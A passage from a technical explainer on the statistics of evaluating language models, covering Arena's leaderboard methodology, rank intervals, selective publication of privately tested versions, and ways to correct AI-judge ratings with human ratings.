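Ordinary best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling them all, for example, doesn't change the choice. The plain Bradley-Terry model is therefore often good enough, and so is a simpler classifier trained to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison. If the opponents are a random selection of answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability is the answer's Borda count, which puts the answers in the same order as Bradley-Terry rewards would. In the example with three answers, the classifier would output 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. If good answers are mostly compared with other good answers, the classifier will underrate them, and the Bradley-Terry model is the better choice.

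Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that modelling the spread of rewards does little to improve the ranking of answers. Across the four parts of RewardBench, PURM picked the better answer 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more often than a single Bradley-Terry model, but the average of five Bradley-Terry models did better than PURM in three of them.

In reinforcement learning, the size of the rewards matters as well, because training balances them against the penalty for moving away from the original model. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving that penalty. Size also matters when a system has to choose between a safe answer and one that is usually better but occasionally terrible, because ranking the possible outcomes isn't enough to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

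## Ranking AI systems from human ratings

A reward model scores single answers, but people choosing an AI system want to know which system is better overall. The best-known ranking based on human ratings comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors write a prompt, compare two answers, and either choose one, call a tie or reject both. Arena has published the code that turns these votes into scores.

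### From votes to scores

Arena first removes some of the votes, using several filters described in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). When many people send the same prompt, Arena keeps only a limited number of those votes, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which someone tries to find out which system is answering, and votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The last filter targets arbitrary voting, but it might also remove votes from some people with unusual tastes.

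Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes. It enters each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie counts as half a win. Counting ties this way makes the stronger system's lead look smaller, as we saw with Davidson's model. The published scores use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Voters compare some pairs of systems far more often than others, so since July 2025 Arena has given each vote a weight inversely proportional to how often that pairing occurs. Suppose a system has 9,000 votes from comparisons with X and 1,000 from comparisons with Y. With these weights, the two opponents count equally, but the 10,000 votes contain only about as much information as 3,600 votes split evenly between them. As a result, Arena's intervals became wider.

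This weighting stops the scores from depending on which pairs Arena showed most, but it can't supply votes on pairs Arena never showed. It helps because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe the votes exactly, for example when two nearly identical systems are compared. If the model were exact, uneven sampling wouldn't bias the scores, and weighting would only add noise. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) slightly overstates the benefit when it says that weighting keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often each system appears.

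For its style-controlled rankings, Arena corrects for length in the way described earlier, and also for features such as formatting:

log-odds of A over B = (S_A − S_B) × ln(10)/400 + Σ βₖxₖ.

Here S is a system's score, xₖ is the difference between the two answers on feature k, and βₖ is the effect of that difference on votes. This correction is useful if voters reward length for its own sake, but less useful if a clear layout is part of what makes an answer good. When Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently in web search, it turned style control off by default for that ranking.

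The same method can correct for the way Arena collects votes. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats with one system into comparisons between two. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and systems from the company whose system had answered earlier in the chat, so it added a term to the model for each effect. Part of the second effect may reflect a real preference, however, because people tend to chat with systems they like.

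Arena used to calculate its intervals by bootstrap but now uses a formula. Let H be the curvature of the weighted log-likelihood at its peak, and let G be the sum of gᵢgᵢᵀ over all votes, where gᵢ is the slope that vote i contributes. The standard formula for the covariance of the scores is then

H⁻¹GH⁻¹.

The inverse curvature is not enough on its own, because it counts a vote with a weight of ten as ten separate votes. Arena reports that the formula and the bootstrap give nearly identical intervals. Both assume that votes are independent, although some people vote many times.

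### From scores to ranks

Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a system's position in the list of all systems sorted by score. The rank spread, which it introduced in November 2025, gives the best and worst positions compatible with the intervals around the scores. A system's best rank is 1 plus the number of systems whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is 1 plus the number of other systems whose upper limit is above its lower limit.

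| System | Interval for the score | Systems entirely above it | Other systems whose upper limit exceeds its lower limit | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1490 to 1510 | none | B | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1485 to 1505 | none | A | 1 to 2 |
| C | 1460 to 1480 | A and B | A and B | 3 |

Before this change, Arena published only each system's best rank, which favoured systems with few votes. If a new system with an interval from 1440 to 1512 joined these three, the old rule would place it joint first, while the new rule would give it a rank spread from 1 to 4.

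### Why a score interval is not a rank interval

Two equally precise scores can have very different rank spreads, because a rank also depends on the other systems' scores. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) analysed a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes and ranked the 45 systems with more than 2,000 votes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a score of 1126 ± 6 and was clearly first. Mistral Medium's score of 1026 was just as precise, but so many systems had similar scores that its rank spread was 10 to 20.

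Rank spreads are also easy to misread. LMArena calls two systems tied if their rank spreads overlap, but spreads can overlap even when there is good evidence that one system is better. In Neuhof and Benjamini's data, OpenAI's o3 had a score interval of 1076 to 1089, entirely above Gemini 2.5 Flash's interval of 1058 to 1070. Their rank spreads still overlapped, at 2 to 7 for o3 and 4 to 8 for Flash, because each system is hard to separate from several others, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which scored between them.

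A rank spread also depends on all the intervals at once. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true score, but if 45 intervals were independent, all 45 would contain their true scores only 10% of the time. Not every miss changes a rank, but a rank spread doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of containing the true rank.

Neuhof and Benjamini therefore test each system against every other and correct for the number of tests. With 44 opponents, the smallest p-value in each direction must be below 0.025/44, the next below 0.025/43, and so on until one fails. The best possible rank is then 1 plus the number of systems that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse. This interval contains a given system's true rank at least 95% of the time, but the guarantee doesn't cover a system we picked because it came first.

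In simulations where some systems were exactly equal, this method's intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with only 66% for a simple bootstrap of the ranks. Without ties, the bootstrap also reached 98%. If ten systems are equally good, the true rank of each is the whole range from 1 to 10, so an interval has to include all of it. But the bootstrap starts from the observed scores, so a system that happened to come first will seldom fall to tenth place in the resampled data.

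Arena's rule, which does not bootstrap ranks, did much better than this result might suggest. Its spreads were identical to the stricter intervals for 23 of the 45 systems, too narrow by that standard for 21, and wider for one. No endpoint differed by more than three places. We should expect roughly this result. If two scores have equally wide intervals and independent errors, Arena separates them when they differ by more than 2.8 standard errors of the difference. A single test at the 5% level would require 1.96, and the first step of the corrected tests requires 3.25.

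### Two votes that decided first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Because trying every possible set would take too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two systems, removed the most influential votes and refitted the model to check that the ranking changed. The method can miss small sets, but refitting confirms every change it reports.

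Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a system ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large influence because a vote pulls on the scores in proportion to the difference between the result and its predicted probability. If a system has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as strongly as a win pushes it up.

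The result mainly shows that the two systems were almost equal. The leader stayed the same in 77% of trials when Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, and in 97% when they removed a random 0.1%. In basketball data, removing 17 of 109,892 games was also enough to change the top team.

A ranking that allows ties should be less sensitive to removing votes. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Arena's older rule, under which several systems could share first place. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, was still enough to change which systems were in first place, but any rule with a cut-off will be sensitive when two intervals barely overlap or barely miss each other.

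The most robust ranking based on human votes came from MT-Bench, in which experts rated answers to 80 prepared questions. Changing the top-ranked system required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that careful questions and expert raters made the ranking more robust. But MT-Bench compared only six systems, and rankings are also more robust when the scores are further apart, so we can't tell how much the questions and raters contributed.

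### Private tests and uneven sampling

Sampling intervals also assume that the published results weren't selected for being favourable. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 systems, they found that some companies had tested many private versions of a system on Arena and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 versions leading up to the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose systems also compete on Arena.

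Suppose a company submits 50 identical versions, and each gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. The standard error of each score is then about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so the company could gain about 14 points by luck alone. With 27 versions, the gain would be about 13 points.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a similar figure from the company's own simulation, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It rejects an estimate of more than 100 points, arguing that the simulation behind it used an arbitrary variance. Our rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate. But 11 points can still matter when scores are close. In Neuhof and Benjamini's data, losing 11 points would have moved o3 from second place to sixth.

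Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, but pooling 3,000 new votes with the first 3,000 only halves it. Using only votes cast after the company chose its version would remove the bias immediately. Arena further argues that choosing the best of several truly different versions is a legitimate use of a benchmark. This is reasonable if the company then releases the version it tested, but Singh and colleagues found that Arena did not guarantee this at the time.

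The second complaint is about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 41 fully open-source systems together received 8.9%. Arena replied that open systems accounted for 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues separately count systems that have public weights but are not fully open-source, which received another 29.7%. Adding this to the 8.9% gives 38.6%.

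Developers can use this data to train systems for the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors write. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from 0 to 70%, a system's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment suggests that access to the data can help a system do well on similar prompts.

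Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 systems had stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. If visitors' prompts become harder after a system retires, its score still reflects the easier ones. The Bradley-Terry model cannot account for this, because it treats the odds between two systems as fixed.

Arena has since started weighting the votes and keeping a public list of retired systems. In September 2025, it began marking a privately tested system's score as preliminary until the system receives enough new votes after its release. A company that wants a ranking before release must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the one tested.

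Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions. Of their recommendations, this would do the most to reduce selective publication. Arena's April 2026 policy still lets companies withdraw unreleased versions and sends them the results privately. It also sets no fixed limit on the number of versions, whereas Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three at a time.

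### Ranking systems by ratings of single answers

Many evaluations ask people to judge each answer separately, for example as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Researchers usually take the majority label for each answer and average the results for each system. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose keeping the uncertainty about each label instead. They fit a Dawid-Skene model with priors. If γ(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to class c and v(c) is the value of that class, the answer's expected credit is

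Σ γ(c) × v(c).

A system's score is the average credit of its answers. Suppose an answer has a 48% probability of being correct (worth 1), 40% of being partly correct (worth 0.5) and 12% of being incorrect (worth 0). Its credit is the expected value, 0.68. If we leave out one rater and the first two probabilities swap, the value of the most probable label drops from 1 to 0.5, but the credit falls only to 0.64.

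Bonagiri and colleagues call a ranking stable if it stays the same when we use only some of the raters. They draw random groups of raters of a fixed size and define stability as the average Kendall's τ between each group's ranking and the ranking from all raters. A value of 1 means every group's ranking is identical to the ranking from all raters. Stability doesn't imply accuracy, since a method that ranked systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

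They tested the method on four datasets. MT-Bench contains preferences between answers, ConvAbuse covers abuse in conversations with two chatbots, QAGS covers the factual accuracy of news summaries, and MSLR the quality of medical summaries. The last three columns show the average standard deviation of a system's rank across groups of raters, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Systems | Raters | Rated items | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene labels | Expected credit |
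|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6 | 65 | 960 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse | 2 | 8 | 2,894 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | 2 | 169 | 953 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR | 6 | 2 | 39 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Expected credit led to steadier ranks only on MT-Bench, and even there it put all six systems in the same order as majority vote. ConvAbuse and QAGS were easy tests, because two systems with clearly different scores will rarely change places. On MSLR, with two raters and 39 items, expected credit did slightly worse than the simpler methods.

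The gain on MT-Bench is also hard to interpret. Its raters compared pairs of answers, and Bonagiri and colleagues converted each win to "correct", each tie to "partly correct" and each loss to "incorrect". An answer that beat a weak opponent and lost to a strong one therefore has conflicting labels, even if both raters judged perfectly. The model would treat this conflict as rater error. A Bradley-Terry model would be a more natural choice for such data.

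In simulations, where the true answers are known, rankings from five labels per item had a stability of 0.988 under majority vote and 0.991 under both Dawid-Skene labels and expected credit. Most of this small gain seems to come from modelling the raters, which both methods do. Expected credit had a larger squared error than Dawid-Skene labels in every setting, and with only three labels per item it did worse than majority vote. It should have had the smallest error if the model's probabilities were right, so the priors probably made the model overestimate the uncertainty in its labels.

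The advantage over majority vote was clearer when some raters deliberately gave wrong answers. When 40% of raters did this, the squared error of the systems' scores was 0.0084 for majority vote, 0.0055 for expected credit and 0.0035 for Dawid-Skene labels. Even then, majority vote put 98.8% of the systems in the right order, compared with 99.8% for expected credit. Bonagiri and colleagues also publish an interval for each system's score, but they calculate it by resampling only the answers, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from using different raters.

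### What a published ranking should report

A ranking should give each system's score, its interval and a range of possible ranks, and explain how they were calculated. It should also give the differences in score as win rates. Systems A and B in the earlier example have intervals centred on 1500 and 1495, so A would win 50.7% of votes against B. We would need about 18,600 direct votes to distinguish this lead from none, and few users would notice it. For close competitors, the table should include the number of direct comparisons and their result, especially if one system is a new version of the other.

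Readers also need to know whose preferences the ranking describes, so its publishers should report the number of voters as well as votes, how much the most active voters contributed, when people voted, and which votes the filters removed. If they correct the scores for style, they should publish the uncorrected scores too. Separate results for different kinds of prompt are useful because the overall order may not hold for a particular task. For example, the prompts that Arena classes as expert-level make up only 5.5% of its total, so they have little influence on the overall score.

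A company's entry should include the exact version tested, how many private versions the company tried, and their scores. If the ranking counts votes cast before the company chose its version, it should also include a score based only on later votes.

Finally, a ranking based on comparisons should report how often people rejected both answers, because the scores don't show whether the top system's answers are acceptable.

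## Adding AI judges to human raters

An AI judge, a language model used as a rater, can rate thousands of answers for the price of a few human ratings. But its errors are partly systematic, so collecting more of its ratings won't by itself make its average match the human average. We can combine its ratings with a few human ones either by using the human ratings to correct the judge's average or by adding the judge to a rating model as another rater with its own errors.

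### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 2,000 answers from a chatbot. People have also checked another 240 of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random, and found 200 good and 40 bad. The judge passes 180 of the good answers (90%) and fails 28 of the bad ones (70%). If θ is the true share of good answers, we expect the judge to pass a share of

p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

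Setting p to 0.8 gives θ = 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If q₁ is the share of good answers that the judge passes and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails, the general formula is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Without the correction, this judge makes a chatbot look better than it is if fewer than 75% of its answers are good, and worse if more than 75% are. The judge also makes differences between chatbots look smaller. Chatbots with 80% and 90% good answers would have pass rates of 78% and 84%.

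The two error rates are themselves estimates. If n is the number of answers that only the judge rated, and people found m₁ good and m₀ bad answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00008, 0.00015 and 0.00031, so most of the uncertainty comes from the error rates. If we knew these rates exactly, the 95% interval would run from 80% to 86%. Because we estimate them from 240 checked answers, it runs from 76% to 91%, and having the judge rate more answers would hardly narrow it. When the judge is barely better than chance, the denominator is small, which makes the interval much wider.

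### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without estimating its error rates. It takes the judge's average on the unchecked answers and adds the average of the human rating minus the judge's rating on the checked ones. People passed 200 of the 240 checked answers and the judge passed 192, so the estimate is 0.80 + 8/240, which is again 83%. The method also works for scores.

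A tuned version starts from the human average instead:

human average + λ × (judge's average on unchecked answers − judge's average on checked answers).

The judge's ratings have no influence if λ is 0, and setting λ to 1 gives the plain version. The value with the smallest variance depends on how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and here it is 0.47. For our example, the methods compare as follows:

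| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 80% | 0.9 | 78–82% |
| Error-rate correction | 83% | 3.9 | 76–91% |
| The 240 human ratings alone | 83% | 2.4 | 79–88% |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 83% | 2.5 | 78–88% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 83% | 2.0 | 79–87% |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples even plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction. In our example, the error-rate correction is also less precise than the human ratings alone, because it uses those ratings only to estimate the error rates and ignores the fact that 200 of 240 randomly chosen answers were good.

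Lee and colleagues show that, even with unlimited AI ratings, the corrected rate can be more precise than the human ratings alone only if the judge is right more than 85% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate on good and bad answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The tuned method is as precise here as about 330 human ratings. Unlimited AI ratings would raise that number only to about 350, because the AI judge's ratings correlate too weakly with the human ones.

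Both versions of prediction-powered inference require the checked answers to be a random sample of the answers we want to evaluate. Suppose the judge passes only 50% of the answers from a weaker chatbot. If the judge's error rates are the same as before, the true share of good answers is 0.2/0.6, or 33%, but the plain method would give 53% if we reused the old checks.

The error-rate correction avoids this problem, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for each chatbot. Suppose a second chatbot writes more convincing wrong answers, so the judge fails only half of them instead of 70%. If 75% of its answers are good, the judge passes 80%, and correcting that with the old error rates gives 83%. The chatbot would seem better than a rival with 80% good answers.

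Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He measures a judge's quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.6 in our example and 0 for a judge that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large's quality as a judge was 0.09 for one language model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. We should therefore have people check some answers from every system we compare, and be wary of any correction if the judge's quality is close to 0.

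### The judge as one more rater

BayesJudge, the model by Zhang and colleagues that combines human and AI judgements, has two unknowns for each pair of answers: u for the preference and v for the tendency to tie. A win for A, a tie and a win for B have probabilities in the proportions

e^u : e^v : e^(−u).

This is Davidson's model with a separate tendency to tie for each pair. Each person forms a verdict with these probabilities and reports it with errors described by a personal error matrix. Each AI judge sees the pair in both orders, and the model adds the judge's order bias, β, to u when A comes first and subtracts it when B comes first. For instance, if u is 0.5 and v is 0, a judge without order bias picks A 51% of the time. With a β of 1, it picks A 79% of the time when A comes first and 19% when A comes second.

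The model updates its estimates after every comparison. Its particle filter keeps 300 guesses about the judges' order biases and finds the most probable u and v for the new pair under each guess. The model then takes the verdict with the highest average probability and counts each person's label in the matching row of their error matrix. If the verdict is A and someone called a tie, the model adds one to the number of times that person has labelled an A as a tie.

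This shortcut treats the verdict as certain and the same for everyone, although the model allows for people reaching different verdicts. A version that divided each count among the three possible verdicts did much worse in simulations, with a total error of 0.39 in the error matrices, compared with 0.06 for the shortcut. But everyone in those simulations started from the same true verdict, which favours the shortcut.

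### Tests of BayesJudge

The main simulation had 1,000 comparisons, two human raters and two AI judges. The model recovered both people's error matrices well and identified a rater who always answered "A". It estimated an order bias of 0.01 for the unbiased judge and 1.40 for the other judge, whose true bias was 2.0 according to the paper's appendix. Ignoring order bias made the labels of new comparisons about 41% less probable under the model, while leaving out the human error matrices made them only 3% less probable.

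For a test on real ratings, Zhang and colleagues used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers scored summaries of news articles. They converted each person's scores into 1,000 comparisons and added GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then hid one person's labels on the test pairs and predicted them from the other labels. The table shows how often the predictions were right:

| Method | Experts | Crowdworkers |
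|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| MACE | 38.0% | 69.1% |
| BayesJudge, human labels only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| BayesJudge, AI judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| BayesJudge, both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the judge greatly improved the predictions for experts but worsened those for crowdworkers even more. Averaged over all eight people, accuracy fell from 59% to 51%, probably because the model gives the judge an order bias but no error matrix. If the judge's taste differs from most people's, the model can only attribute the difference to mistakes by those people. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage because the more numerous crowdworkers no longer determine the result, but it is one only if we want to know what experts think.

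The judges' order biases differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost none, and GPT-4o-mini moderately favoured the second summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs, and the first summary in both orders for only one pair.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many people the model needs before experts' error matrices look different from crowdworkers'. With one expert and one crowdworker, the matrices were hard to tell apart. With one expert and three crowdworkers, the crowdworkers' pattern appeared but the expert's was unclear. The difference became clear only with two experts and four crowdworkers. They conclude that each group needs at least two people, but they judged this from plots for a few panels, none with exactly two of each. Each person had also labelled hundreds of pairs, far more than most raters label in sparse data.

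The model's uncertainty about a pair had a rank correlation of 0.40 with how much the eight people disagreed. Some correlation is expected, because the model calculates its uncertainty partly from the same labels. On MT-Bench, with two human labels per comparison, BayesJudge predicted 71.3% of hidden labels correctly, compared with 67.2% for GLAD. The test set was small, so this lead amounts to about five predictions.

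### Ten judges are not ten independent raters

BayesJudge and the Dawid-Skene model both treat every additional AI judge as independent evidence, but AI judges often make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes contain about as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven companies. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. A tenth would add only 0.03, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6.

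The majority vote of the nine AI judges was right on 72% of the items. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model was right on 70.7% of these items, slightly worse than majority vote. It beat majority vote in only one of the four datasets tested, by 0.8 percentage points. The best single judge matched or beat the panel in each dataset, but we need human labels to find out which judge is best.

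Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent correlation between them. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with about 0.44 for two models from the same company. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. All nine judges are older models, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

Some of these shared errors may only reflect disagreement among people. If 55 of 100 people choose one label and 45 choose another, nine judges that all choose the second label are all counted as wrong. But this can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where the better answer is fixed beforehand. Ten human labels on the sentence pairs and two similar datasets were worth four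 to six independent votes.

A panel can still work well when a task is clear. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) took the majority vote of eleven language models on four standard tasks. When the models sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 types, their vote reached an F1 of 0.987 against the human labels. The vote was less reliable at judging why one scientific paper cites another, which takes more interpretation. Human ratings of a random sample will reveal mistakes that several judges share, but adding another AI judge probably won't.

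### Probabilities instead of labels

A judge that gives an answer a 55% chance of being good and one that gives it a 95% chance would both pass it. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether keeping the probability helps when estimating differences between groups, such as how much more often left-leaning news outlets publish opinion than centrist ones. They asked three language models for the probability of each category in news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, and compared these probabilities with hard labels, which keep only the most probable category.

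Without human correction, probabilities gave smaller errors than hard labels in only five of nine comparisons. After a correction like plain prediction-powered inference, their errors were smaller in all nine, by 3% to 21%. They were also smaller in all nine with a second method, which learns from the human labels how to use the model's output, but by only 0.6% to 4%.

For example, a judge might pass every answer in two equally large groups, while people approve of 95% of the first group and 55% of the second. If the judge's probabilities are also 95% and 55%, the variance of the difference between human and AI ratings is 0.148, compared with 0.188 for hard labels. With a smaller variance, a few human ratings can correct the judge's average rating more precisely. If the judge gave every answer the same probability, there would be no gain.

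Correction doesn't always reduce the error. For the reports of protests, the uncorrected estimates were closer to the truth than estimates corrected with 450 human labels, because the correction added more error through random variation than it removed by reducing bias. But we need human labels to know this, and more AI labels would not remove the bias in the uncorrected estimates.

### When human ratings remain the reference

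If we want to know what people think, human ratings define the right answer, even if an AI judge is more consistent. For a factual question, an outside check is better than human ratings or an AI judge. Yet many researchers rely on AI judges or other automatic measures without checking them. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on measuring how confident language models are in their answers. Of the 61 that judged the answers automatically, only 14 compared those judgements with human ones.

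We also can't tell from a judge's accuracy how much its errors affect a conclusion. Ilia and Aziz used human and automatic judgements to rank seven measures of a model's confidence. When the automatic judgements were poor, the measure that ranked first with human judgements dropped to fourth place or lower on average in nine of twelve settings. Repeating the whole analysis on the human-checked items therefore helps show whether the conclusion holds.

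Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that when a model and a person label a text differently, the person isn't automatically right. They repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three human coders (themselves). Every model except one older one agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most on texts that divided the coders, and clearer instructions increased agreement.

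But a model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still be unable to replace them. Suppose people split evenly between "yes" and "no" on each text in a set, and a model always says "yes". The model agrees with a randomly chosen person half the time, as often as two people agree with each other, but it says "yes" 100% of the time, compared with 50% for people.

Comparing a judge only with majority labels causes a similar problem. Suppose 60% of people find each of 100 comments rude. The majority label is then "rude" for all of them, so a judge that calls every comment rude appears perfect, while one that answers like a randomly chosen person matches only 60% of the labels. Correcting the first judge with majority labels doesn't help, because the corrected share of rude comments is still 100%.

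We can avoid this by comparing the judge with the individual ratings of randomly chosen people. Their ratings average 0.4 lower than the judge's, so prediction-powered inference gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the share of people who find a typical comment rude. If a minority sees these comments differently, we need enough ratings from its members to correct the judge separately for that group.
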